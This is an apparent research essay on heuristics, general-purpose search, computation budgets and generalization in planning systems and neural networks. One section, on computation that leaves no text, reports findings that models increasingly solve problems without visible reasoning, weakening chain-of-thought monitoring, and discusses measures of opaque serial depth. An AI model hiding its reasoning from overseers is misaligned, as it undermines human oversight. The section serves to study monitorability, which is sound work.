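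In a comment on Wentworth's post, Leon Lang doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction. Someone planning a grocery trip gets a useful shortlist of times if she considers only her calendar, but she learns very little if she considers only the frozen food. Lang suspected that knowing which constraints to drop takes a good deal of prior understanding. Classical planners avoid this difficulty by always dropping the same kind of constraint.

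### A delivery in which nothing is undone

In a standard planning language, each action lists the facts it needs, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The delete relaxation ignores the facts an action makes false, so a fact that becomes true stays true.

Suppose a depot, a shop and a house stand along one road, in that order. A van is at the depot and a parcel is at the shop. The goal is to have the parcel at the house and the van back at the depot. The van can be in three places, and the parcel can be in any of those or in the van, which makes seven possible facts. There are ten actions of three kinds.

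| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false (ignored) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive from X to its neighbour Y (4 versions) | van at X | van at Y | van at X |
| Load at X (3 versions) | van at X, parcel at X | parcel in van | parcel at X |
| Unload at X (3 versions) | van at X, parcel in van | parcel at X | parcel in van |

The planner starts with the facts that are true now and repeatedly adds everything that some action could make true:

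1. At the start, the van is at the depot and the parcel is at the shop.
2. After one round, the van is also at the shop.
3. After two rounds, the van is also at the house, and the parcel is also in the van.
4. After three rounds, the parcel is also at the house and at the depot.

Both goals are now true. The planner then works backwards to find which actions it used: drive to the shop, load, drive to the house, unload. The estimate is therefore 4. The real plan takes six actions because the van also has to drive back past the shop to the depot. In the relaxed problem, the van still counts as being at the depot after it drives away, so it doesn't need to return.

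The estimate is wrong, but it still points the search in the right direction. Once the van reaches the shop, there are three possible actions.

| Next action | Estimate afterwards | Actions really needed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load the parcel | 3 | 4 |
| Drive on to the house | 4 | 6 |
| Drive back to the depot | 4 | 6 |

This calculation doesn't depend on vans or parcels. The planner uses the lists of what actions need and do to compute the kind of advice that a person had to put in GPS's table of connections. Plans for separate facts can't interfere with each other in the relaxed problem, which rules out the Sussman anomaly. Geffner explains that the planner can therefore join these plans end to end, so the calculation takes only low polynomial time.

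The relaxation misleads a planner when a problem is hard because of what actions use up or undo. Suppose a worker must walk down a one-way corridor to tighten two loose nuts on a gate, and each spanner works only once. She is carrying one spanner and standing next to another, one step from the gate. In the relaxed problem, one spanner can tighten both nuts, so the estimate is 3: walk, tighten, tighten. Picking up the second spanner leaves the estimate at 3, but walking to the gate lowers it to 2. A search that follows the estimate therefore sends her to the gate with one spanner, where she can't finish the job or go back.

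In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tried six standard heuristics on 90 problems from Spanner, a domain used in planning competitions, and each solved only 30.

### One environment, many goals

A heuristic can serve many goals if it takes the goal as an input, as straight-line distance does, or doesn't need the goal, as with "find a free slot first". A stored list of distances to Seattle would not help when the goal is Denver.

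Wentworth argues that such rules should be common because an environment has stable constraints, such as physical laws, human laws, and limits on time and money. The same few constraints tend to be the bottleneck whatever someone is trying to do, so generating heuristics by relaxing the others will produce similar heuristics each time.

Different goals also tend to share intermediate steps, such as getting money, a pattern alignment researchers call instrumental convergence. tailcalled (2022) argues in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* that general methods exist only because real problems have subtasks in common. "No free lunch" theorems imply that all algorithms do equally well when averaged over every conceivable task. A program that does arithmetic correctly scores highest on a test that rewards right answers and lowest on one that penalises them, but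 people rarely encounter the second kind of test.

Wentworth's most speculative reason is natural abstraction, the idea that distant parts of the world affect each other only through a few summary quantities, because noise wipes out the rest. For example, a factory's prices and delivery dates might affect a shop's customers, but the position of each machine would not. Improving those summary quantities would then help with many goals. This is plausible for factories, but Wentworth doesn't test it in the post.

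The pattern can fail even when the environment stays the same. Suppose a driver wants to run in a new engine by driving exactly 100 km and finishing at home. At the start, her straight-line distance from home is zero, and every road she could take increases it. If she ignores the map but keeps the distance requirement, relaxation still gives her a useful heuristic, which is the number of kilometres left to drive. A method for generating heuristics can therefore handle a change of goal that a fixed stock of distance heuristics can't.

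Logan Zoellner replied to tailcalled with a harder case, arguing that winning at Go and factoring large numbers seem to have no subgoals in common. tailcalled answered that people use different algorithms for the two, as we would expect from the argument. Within Go, many positions share patterns that a player can learn once and reuse. tailcalled's answer seems fair, but it means that shared subgoals explain generality only across problems that have them in common.

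### Are stored solutions heuristics?

A planner can also save work by storing solutions to subproblems that come up often. Wentworth says these aren't heuristics, because they mostly speed up a search without steering it. Lucius Bushnaq disagrees. He describes a broader rule, in which a planner facing a problem that looks hard finds the most closely related problem that looks easy. A relaxed problem is easier because it has fewer constraints, and a memorised one is easier because the answer is already known. Antoine de Scorraille sides with Wentworth. He compares heuristics to avoiding unnecessary calculations, and stored solutions to keeping a record of calculations already done.

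Wentworth is right about exact repeats. If a route planner has stored the best route from Sacramento to Portland, looking it up gives the same answer as working it out again. But if the driver wants to go somewhere just outside Portland, the planner can use the stored route as a heuristic for where to look first.

Planners also use pattern databases, which store solutions to a relaxed version of the problem. In the eight puzzle, a program can ignore every tile except 1, 2 and 3, and store the number of moves needed from each of the 3,024 arrangements of those tiles and the blank. During the search, it uses these numbers to estimate how many moves remain. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) learned programs that choose what the databases should cover in a given domain, and these programs matched or beat the best existing method in four of seven domains.

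The dispute over whether stored answers count as heuristics matters mainly for testing. A system with enough stored answers can search efficiently on familiar problems even if it can't produce a heuristic for an unfamiliar one. If we count those answers as heuristics, we could easily conclude that the system is general when it has only memorized a lot.

### Learning heuristics for one domain

A planner builds a new delete relaxation for every problem. Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson (2023) point out in *Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search* that planners normally list every fact and action for the objects in a problem. With 100 places along the road and 50 parcels, the delivery problem would have 5,150 facts and 10,198 actions. A method meant to cover every instance of a domain can't start from such a list, because the list changes with each instance.

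Learning is one way to reuse experience. Corrêa and his colleagues gave a language model the description of a domain and asked it to write a heuristic in Python. They did this 25 times per domain, tested the results on small training problems, and kept the best one. The heuristics chosen from DeepSeek R1's output solved 373 of 720 larger problems in eight domains. The best standard heuristic solved 324, even though it ran in a much faster planner. For Spanner, the model's heuristic assigned a different spanner to each nut and added a large penalty if there were too few spanners, which is the information the relaxation loses.

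Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, trained a separate neural network for each domain. The network guided a search on training problems, and the results of the search were used to improve the network. Networks trained on problems with fewer than 30 blocks solved problems with 488 blocks without any search, by taking the move they rated best.

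The next table gives the percentage of competition test problems solved in six domains. LAMA is a strong domain-independent planner that learns nothing beforehand. Time limits differed between the experiments, so small differences in the percentages mean little.

| Domain | LAMA | Heuristic written by DeepSeek R1, with search | Trained network, without search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 61% | 73% | 100% |
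| Spanner | 33% | 78% | 100% |
| Transport | 77% | 66% | 73% |
| Rovers | 79% | 36% | 24% |
| Sokoban | 44% | 33% | 14% |
| Floortile | 13% | 4% | 20% |

Adding search to the trained network raised its score on Sokoban to 32% but cut its score on Spanner to 27%. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute this partly to the very large number of possible actions in the test problems, and partly to the network being better at comparing moves from one position than at comparing positions across a whole search.

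Systems can also learn subgoals for a domain. In *Revisiting Landmarks*, Hanou, Dumančić and de Weerdt (2025) present a program that learns general landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point, from five small solved problems per domain. For deliveries, it can learn a loop: reach a package, pick it up, go to the target, drop it, and repeat until none are left. In four domains where the program found such loops, at least one version explored fewer states than the standard heuristic alone. In two others, Barman and Floortile, the program solved almost no problems.

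*Planning with Transformers* (2026) reports success rates above 99% on unseen Blocksworld and Pancake Puzzle problems, and 92% on the Tower of Hanoi with up to 15 discs. Like the other systems here, the model was generalising to new instances of domains it had already trained on.

### Heuristics for domains outside the training set

Geffner wrote in 2018 that a learner could infer a heuristic for a single problem, but not one valid for all problems. Two results from 2026, one much stronger than the other, show that this is out of date.

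Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026), in *GADAR*, trained a neural network that takes the domain description as part of its input and chooses actions without searching. They trained it on seven domains and tested it on an eighth, rotating through all eight. It solved an average of 22.6% of large problems from the unseen domain, compared with 3.3% for random moves. Its results ranged from 68% on Visitall, where an agent has to visit a set of locations, to 6% on Gripper and 4% on Logistics. It averaged 58.3% on domains included in its training.

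An earlier version of the network had the full domain description but solved only 0.6% of problems in unseen domains. It improved when Mangannavar and colleagues added explicit links from each action to the actions that need its results, and information about which actions and objects matter for the goal. Much of this resembles the first stage of the delete relaxation, so the network transferred to new domains largely after its designers had supplied part of the information that a heuristic generator would compute. They added these features together, so it isn't clear which mattered most. The network probably failed on Logistics because it ignores names, and loading a truck has the same structure in the domain description as loading an aeroplane.

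In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had more success by producing a general heuristic directly. Language models repeatedly rewrote a heuristic's code, and an evolutionary process kept versions that worked well on 100 problems from ten domains. The best evolved heuristic solved 368 of 720 problems in eight other domains, while the best of 19 existing heuristics solved 352. Each run cost about $16 to $33 in model fees.

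The winning heuristic is a variant of the delete relaxation. It counts the actions in a relaxed plan, then adds a penalty whenever the plan changes the same thing, such as the van's location, more than once, and another for each unmet goal. On the delivery problem above, this gives 12, twice the true cost. The overestimate does no harm in a greedy search, which uses only the order of the options. Gestrin and Seipp started this run from a heuristic that gave no guidance and didn't show the models the relaxation method, but concluded that the models had memorised it. A very different evolved heuristic, which uses no relaxed plans, solved 333 problems.

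### Can a system make its own heuristics?

Nathan Helm-Burger suggested, in a comment on Wentworth's post, that people could measure an agent's generality by testing whether it generates and uses new heuristics. He expected an agent that can do this in a targeted way to handle novel tasks far better than one that keeps reusing a few old ones. He didn't design a test, but the planning research suggests how one might work:

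1. Write pairs of new domains that differ in one rule. In one version of the corridor, spanners last forever, and in the other each works once.
2. Replace meaningful names with arbitrary ones, so that a language model can't rely on them. This matters even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which outperformed the best planners on standard tasks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025).
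3. Give the system the rules but no solved examples, and ask it for a heuristic as a program.
4. Run that program in a simple, fixed search, and count the states explored on problems of several sizes.
5. Swap the heuristics within each pair. A heuristic made for single-use spanners should do better in that corridor than one made for spanners that last.

The swap is the most important part because without it, a system could pass by submitting the same decent heuristic every time. The comparison should also include the delete relaxation, a standard calculation, since a system that can't beat it hasn't shown much ability to tailor its heuristics.

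Corrêa and his colleagues came fairly close to such a test, but their domains were well known. Their prompt also included example heuristics for two other domains and a list of common mistakes, and they used training problems to choose among 25 attempts. The results show that the model and the selection process can together produce useful heuristics for a domain, but not how much the model relied on having read about similar problems.

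Helm-Burger's contrast between generating heuristics and reusing them is also less clear than it looks. A classical planner applies the same calculation to every problem but gets a different estimate function each time, so we could say it reuses one heuristic or generates thousands. The swap test avoids this ambiguity because it checks whether the guidance changes appropriately when the rules change.

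Some general systems would fail a test that requires them to report their heuristic. A SAT solver may have no separate heuristic to report, and an agent that acts well in a new domain may be unable to write down what guides it. A tester could instead change one rule of the domain and see whether the system changes which options it tries first.

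## Must a general-purpose search spend more computation on harder problems?

Good heuristics reduce the work of a search, but they rarely make every problem equally easy. A system that spends the same effort on every problem will either waste time on easy ones or fail on hard ones, so spending more computation on harder problems looks like a sign of general search.

### What a fixed number of steps rules out

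Suppose a machine must decide whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. It can do any number of operations at once in each step, but each operation combines only two values. After one step, a result can depend on at most two of the original digits, after two steps on four, and after k steps on 2ᵏ. Five steps are therefore enough for 32 digits but not for 33. With 33, the result after five steps can't depend on every digit, but changing any digit changes the right answer, so no amount of training can make five steps enough.

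A feed-forward network passes information once through a fixed stack of layers, so it also has a fixed number of steps. The simple counting argument doesn't apply to transformers, because each layer can draw on the whole input. But *Searching for Search* points out that a transformer still has a fixed maximum number of serial steps per prediction, so it can't run an algorithm that needs more, even one that is simple to describe.

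Language models can get past the cap by writing out their reasoning. Each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes becomes part of its next input. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run up to 100,000 layers in sequence.

Memory can also replace computation steps, up to a point. A table of answers for every string of 32 binary digits would have about 4.3 billion entries, and each additional digit would double the number of entries.

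### Similar problems, very different difficulty

A system can't simply set its budget by the size of the problem. The standard illustration is random 3-satisfiability (3-SAT), in which each bracket of a SAT formula, called a clause, joins three randomly chosen variables, some of them negated. A clause rules out one in eight of the possible assignments, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has on average

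2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

solutions. For 100 variables, this gives:

| Clauses | Clauses per variable | Average number of solutions | What a typical search meets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 2 | about 3 × 10¹⁸ | Almost any sensible choices lead to a solution |
| 427 | 4.27 | about 220,000 | Many choices look fine until late, then fail |
| 800 | 8 | practically zero | Contradictions turn up early |

In the early 1990s, computer scientists found that difficulty peaks near 4.27 clauses per variable. Around that ratio, roughly half of the formulas have no solution, and the average number of solutions is as high as 220,000 only because some of the others have a great many. All three formulas look like the same kind of random list, but the 800-clause one is usually much easier to settle than the 427-clause one, even though it is nearly twice as long.

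### Curves of success against computation

"Spends more computation on harder problems" combines three properties: using more steps when a problem needs them, turning extra steps into better answers, and knowing when to stop. A tester can separate them by measuring success at several levels of difficulty and several budgets. Here are made-up results for an imaginary system:

| Steps allowed | Easy problems solved | Medium | Hard |
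| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 95% | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 95% | 90% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 90% | 80% |

Each column can be plotted as a curve. The curves for medium and hard problems rise, so extra steps improve this system's answers on those problems. To find out whether the system uses more steps when needed, the tester removes the limit and marks on each curve how many steps it takes. If it always takes 100, it wastes 90 steps on every easy problem and scores 50 percentage points lower on the hard ones than it could with more steps.

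To test whether a system knows when to stop on an individual problem, the tester compares its success at the point where it stops with the best success on the curve. A system that sets its budget by the length of the input would seem to budget well on mazes, but on 3-SAT it would give the 800-clause formula more time than the harder 427-clause one.

*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its experiments force a network to repeat a block of layers a fixed number of times, which tests whether the network can use another repetition. The paper leaves for later work the question of whether the network can choose the right number.

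A success rate that rises with more computation is only weak evidence of skill, because guessing produces the same pattern. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right and the system can check its guesses, 100 guesses succeed 63% of the time and 500 succeed 99% of the time. A better search needs fewer steps to reach the same success rate, and the number of steps it needs grows more slowly as problems get harder.

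### Small mazes, then large ones

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 repetitions solved about half of 13 × 13 mazes, and over 70% when given five more repetitions without further training. Feed-forward networks of equal depth did worse and could not take extra steps.

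Running the networks for much longer made them worse. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this "overthinking" and found a remedy. Let x be the maze and φₖ the network's working state after k repetitions. The earlier networks computed

φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁)

where r is the repeated block. They received the maze only at the start, so errors could build up until the state no longer described it. Bansal and colleagues changed this to

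φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁, x)

which supplies the maze again at every repetition. They also changed the training. They ran the network for a random number of repetitions, treated the half-finished result as a new starting point, and trained the network to reach the solution from there. This discouraged it from learning tricks that work only on, say, the fifth repetition.

These networks, still trained only on 9 × 9 mazes, solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes. Without the new training method they solved 83%, and without the repeated input they failed. They also solved 74% of 201 × 201 mazes, and most of the failed solutions got only one pixel wrong.

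The networks settled on an answer and stayed there, so they didn't need a rule for stopping. When the researchers replaced a network's working state with one from a different maze, it went back to solving the maze it had been given. Training networks to finish quickly seems to have been harmful. In a preliminary experiment, networks trained with a penalty on running time solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 ones.

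Large mazes of this kind require more work but no new ideas, which probably helped. Closing off dead ends until only the route is left solves any maze without loops, and a bigger maze just takes more rounds. Chess has no such rule, and the gains there were much smaller. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles in a collection and tested them on harder ones. Their changes improved accuracy by about 4% and prevented the decline that other networks showed after about 70 repetitions.

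In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) found that more varied training data fixed some failures in maze networks but didn't help the networks extrapolate. They also found cases of goal misgeneralization, in which a network learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

### Looped transformers

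Researchers have since applied the same idea to transformers by repeating a block of layers. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that extra loops let these models solve progressively harder tasks, but that too many loops still make them worse. One existing stopping rule ends the computation when the model's predicted answers barely change from one loop to the next. The rule worked better when combined with a measure of the model's uncertainty. A likely reason is that an answer can stop changing when the model is stuck as well as when it has finished.

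*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) gives what it describes as the first guarantees on how far a trained looped transformer can go beyond its training depth. It finds that the learned rule that carries information further with each loop also determines when more loops become harmful.

Settling on a fixed answer isn't always the right remedy. A cellular automaton is a grid whose cells all update by the same rule at every tick. A network that simulates one has to keep changing its state, so *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that a fixed point is the wrong target for this task. Still, a technique designed to produce fixed points helped, and a model that used it extrapolated to 60 steps in every training run.

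Another approach is to vary how many loops the model runs before stopping during training. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), random stopping made predictions more stable across different numbers of loops. Learned stopping often gave a better balance of accuracy and stability, but it could also stabilise a poor method. If accuracy stays flat as the number of loops changes, the system may therefore have found the answer or settled on a bad procedure, and only the level of accuracy distinguishes the two.

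### Time to think in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a hasty push can make a level impossible to solve, so thinking before the first move is especially valuable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tests this on a network that chooses moves directly, with no hand-written search. The researchers made the network stand still at the start of a level while it continued to compute. Six "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7%, and more than 16 brought a slight drop.

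The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels where short-sighted play does badly, the network without thinking steps pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, and six thinking steps prevented the mistake. The network's internal state also contained a readable plan, which became more accurate as the network had more time.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same pattern in a similar agent on 1,000 levels that were harder than its training levels. The researchers imposed the pause in both experiments, so the gains show that the networks could benefit from extra time, but not whether they would pause without this intervention.

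### Reasoning models on hard puzzles

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Because the model itself determines how long the chain is, all three properties can be tested.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles whose size they could vary: the Tower of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle, Blocks World and a river crossing. The models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they were well below their limits (64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek). On easy puzzles, they often found the right answer early and then went on exploring wrong ones.

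Critics replied that some of these failures came from the test. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs needs 32,767 moves. Listing them would take about 164,000 tokens at five tokens per move, so a model that declined to do so might still have understood the puzzle. The river crossing was a worse test, because it has no solution with a three-person boat and six or more pairs of people. A model that notices this is right to write less.

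These objections are strong for the largest puzzles, but they don't explain why models wrote less on solvable puzzles that fitted easily within the limit. Ten discs, for example, need only 1,023 moves. Still, the Tower of Hanoi is a poor measure of how a system responds to difficulty, because each extra disc doubles the length of the answer while the method stays the same. Random 3-SAT would be better, since a tester can change the difficulty while the answer remains a list of 100 values.

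The results also depend on which attempts researchers average. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) plots reasoning tokens against puzzle size for o3-mini using successful attempts only. The plot therefore shows how many tokens the model uses when it solves a puzzle, but leaves out the puzzles on which it stopped without solving them.

Longer reasoning doesn't always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe. Raising the reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler sets of questions, and long reasoning hurt performance only on more complex ones.

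The amount of text a model writes while reasoning may not track a problem's difficulty. In the maze experiments of *Performative Thinking?* (2025), longer reasoning went with harder mazes when the mazes resembled the training data, but the correlation vanished on mazes generated in other ways. The paper concludes that length reflects how unfamiliar a problem is, rather than how much computation it would take to solve from scratch. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) gives a similar warning and notes that attempts to match the length of models' reasoning to the effort of human thinking have drawn objections.

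### Computation that leaves no text

The length of a chain of thought also doesn't measure what the model computes without writing. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The human time for 50% success has doubled roughly every year since 2019, though the 95% interval for the doubling time is wide, at 167 to 691 days.

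In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take at most about six minutes. AISI and Ward's team used different problems, so their figures don't form a single trend.

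One reason is that the underlying models are better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that unwritten reasoning improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) attributes shorter chains of thought mainly to stronger models making fewer mistakes and backtracking less. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and that nobody concludes from this that Sol is hiding its reasoning.

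Even meaningless text can add useful computation. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer mathematics questions immediately, its score rose from 45% to 51% if the prompt included filler such as "1 2 3". The filler lets the model do more computation in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps, because the model feeds no intermediate results back through it.

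A fair test must therefore count computation directly. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes one measure, based on the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as written reasoning. The introduction to a Chinese edition of Raschka's article quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, their unwritten reasoning has improved much more than the number of steps available for it has grown.

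### Breadth without extra steps

A chess engine can spend longer on a hard position than on an easy one, and it still plays only chess. Spending more computation on harder problems therefore isn't enough to make a search general-purpose, though it's less obvious whether a general-purpose search must do it.

A general-purpose search need not spend more computation on harder problems if the problems have a limit on their size. The earlier system that picks from a few hundred formulas could cover many kinds of problem with little variation in effort. A language model that answers immediately may take the same number of steps on a one-minute question as on a 40-minute one. But if the class includes problems of any length, every fixed number of steps will fail on some of them, by the argument about odd and even strings. Most broad classes include such problems, since a user who can ask for a trip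 with three stops can also ask for one with 300.

A search must be able to turn extra steps into better answers to have most kinds of breadth that people care about. Choosing the number of steps well mostly affects how much computation the search uses. Suppose that out of 1,000 problems, 990 need 10 steps each and the other 10 need 10,000 each. A system that always takes 10,000 steps solves them all in 10 million steps. A system that takes only the steps each problem needs also solves them all, but in 109,900 steps, about 91 times fewer.

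If there is no limit to how hard the problems can be, no budget fixed in advance will always be enough, so a general system also needs a way to decide when it has finished. This is easy when it can recognise a solution. A SAT solver, for example, can stop when every clause is true. It is much harder when there may be no solution, because the solver has to rule out every possibility before concluding that none exists. For some kinds of problem, no procedure can always determine whether to continue.

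A tester who wants to use this criterion as evidence of breadth would need to plot the curves for one system across several unrelated domains. Bansal and colleagues trained separate networks for mazes, chess puzzles and strings of digits, so a network that can solve a maze hundreds of squares wide would still need new training to solve chess puzzles.

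## What counts as handling a new goal or an unfamiliar problem?

A network that solves mazes larger than any it trained on has handled a problem that is only slightly new. Learning chess from a rulebook would be a much bigger step. People call both "generalization", so a claim that a system generalizes means little until we know how much the test differed from anything the system had encountered before.

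### Four steps of novelty

| What is new | Example | What would rule out recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The instance | A sliding-tile puzzle scrambled in a way the system hasn't met | More possible scrambles than it could store |
| The goal, in a known world | A robot that has only fetched parcels has to visit A, then B, and never enter C | A goal for which every plan learned in training fails |
| The world | A Tower of Hanoi in which discs can't move directly between A and C | A rule change made after training, which breaks the usual solution |
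| The kind of goal | A planner that has always looked for the shortest route has to find the one that leaves the driver most options if a road closes | A record showing that nobody translated the request into a familiar kind of goal |

Solving a new instance is stronger evidence against memorization when the domain is large. The eight puzzle has 181,440 solvable arrangements, so a program could easily store the best move for each. The fifteen puzzle has about 10 trillion. A system that solves random scrambles of the larger puzzle almost certainly uses something more compact than a table, though it may be unable to solve any other puzzle.

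Testing new goals takes more care, because an old habit can satisfy them by accident. If every exit in training was on the east side of a building, a robot that ignores its instructions and heads east will still pass any test where the new exit is also on the east side. The tester has to put the new goal somewhere the habit doesn't lead, such as the west side.

A problem isn't new if it is an old one with different labels. For example, the game in which players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and win by holding three that add up to 15, is equivalent to noughts and crosses on a magic square. A program that has mastered noughts and crosses only needs to recognize this equivalence to play the number game, however unfamiliar it looks.

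A system should get credit for handling a new kind of goal only if it translates the goal into a form its search can use. An ordinary search can handle three-stage goals in the ten-room building once somebody adds the number of completed stages to the state, but then that person has done the new part. To test whether the system can do it, a tester would have to give it the request as the user stated it.

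These steps don't measure difficulty. A new Sokoban level can be much harder than a simple game with unfamiliar rules.

### Would an unpredictable world produce general search?

Wentworth argued that training favours general search because it is compact. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the post, thought Wentworth had missed a more direct pressure towards generality. Agents in the real world often face problems unlike any they have met, so they can't have memorised even a roughly correct response. If failure is fatal, only agents that can work out a response survive. Wentworth agreed that he had missed Ruthenis's argument.

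Suppose an animal meets one such problem a year and dies if it fails. An animal that guesses right half the time has about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten years, while one that solves 95% of them has about a 60% chance. Over many generations, that difference in survival is a very large advantage.

The argument holds only if the problems are common, dangerous and impossible to handle with a simple rule. The last condition is doubtful for many animals. Freezing or running away works against many unfamiliar threats, and a beetle that lays hundreds of eggs can reproduce successfully even if unfamiliar problems kill most of its young. So an unpredictable world favors some simpler strategies as well as general search.

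Ruthenis added that machine learning already applies a similar pressure, because developers avoid repeating training examples. This penalises pure memorisation, but a fresh example is often a new instance of a familiar problem, and a system can do well on those with methods that work in only one domain. Training would push a system towards handling new worlds only if developers kept changing the worlds.

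### New goals from familiar subgoals

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, trained agents to pursue goals they had never seen, written in linear temporal logic (LTL). Their method, GenZ-LTL, trains agents on one small task at a time, in which they must reach certain states while avoiding others, and never on a whole formula.

When the agent receives a new formula, a standard procedure turns it into a Büchi automaton, a small state machine that tracks progress. For "reach A, then B, and never enter C", the automaton stays in its first state until the agent reaches A, and in its second until the agent reaches B. After that, the only remaining requirement is to stay out of C. In each state, the program lists the subgoals that would make progress and the events that would make the task fail. It picks one subgoal using learned estimates of success and danger, and the policy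 pursues that subgoal until the automaton changes state. If a subgoal takes too long, the agent tries another.

Suppose a world has non-overlapping regions in four colours. Each subgoal is to reach one colour while avoiding some, all or none of the other three, so there are 4 × 8 = 32 subgoals. There are 32¹², or about a billion billion, chains of 12 such subgoals. An agent that can achieve each of the 32 subgoals from wherever it is can attempt any of these chains.

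GenZ-LTL further reduces the number of distinct problems where it can. A robot might have a separate distance sensor for each colour. Once it has a subgoal, the program merges the readings into two sets, distances to the target and distances to anything forbidden. "Reach green, avoid blue" and "reach red, avoid yellow" then become the same problem. This requires the sensors to work the same way for every colour.

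Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with four other methods on 16 unseen formulas. Half the formulas were for a 7 × 7 grid with letters in random places, and half were for a simulated robot moving among randomly placed coloured regions. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | Grid | Grid, more complex formulas | Robot | Robot, more complex formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 95% | 99% | 98% |
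| DeepLTL | 87% | 76% | 91% | 87% |
| RAD-embeddings | 90% | 82% | 94% | 70% |
| GCRL-LTL | 87% | 65% | 88% | 70% |
| LTL2Action | 62% | 24% | 57% | 12% |

The rivals fail when their input is unlike what they trained on. DeepLTL's policy receives a whole sequence of subgoals, and it trained only on sequences up to a certain length, so longer ones are unfamiliar. RAD-embeddings has a similar problem with unfamiliar automata. GenZ-LTL's policy receives only the current subgoal, which is of a kind it has trained on, however strange the whole formula is. It also handled goals with no end, such as visiting several regions forever while avoiding another. In the robot's world, it entered the forbidden region in 3% to 7% of those runs, compared with 13% to 40% for the two rivals that could attempt them.

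Working on one subgoal at a time has the weakness we saw in the Sussman anomaly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this weakness can make their method fail on an achievable goal.

GenZ-LTL reaches new goals in a known environment. Each run is also a new instance because the layout is random. But the grid agent can't control the robot, and neither agent could play a game with different rules.

### Old problems under new names

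It is harder to tell whether a problem is new to a language model, because nobody can easily list what was in its training data. Planning researchers have a simple test for recall, which is to replace every meaningful name in a problem with an arbitrary one. This makes no difference to a classical planner. For example, "Drive the van from the depot to the shop" might become "flib the zorn from gack to purl".

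In the 2025 test by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, GPT-5 solved about as many standard competition problems as the planner LAMA. When the researchers scrambled the names in the problems, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 all solved fewer, though the drop was smaller than for earlier models. Renaming still affected the performance of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

It would be easy to conclude that the difference measures memorisation, but names carry real information. Someone who reads "van" and "parcel" can guess that the van should go to the parcel first. That is a heuristic from general knowledge, and a person would also miss it if the names were nonsense. To separate the two explanations, a tester could scramble the names in a famous domain and in one written after the model's training. Here are made-up results:

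| Domain | Ordinary names | Scrambled names | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Written after training | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

The model can't have memorized solutions to the new domain, so the 10 points there roughly measure how much the meaning of the names helps. The extra 20 points on the famous domain probably come from training on text about it.

Even a test with scrambled names could underestimate recall. Blocksworld has a distinctive set of actions, and a strong model might recognise it under any names. Scrambling also leaves the underlying world the same, so a model that passes has shown that it can work from the stated rules of an existing world.

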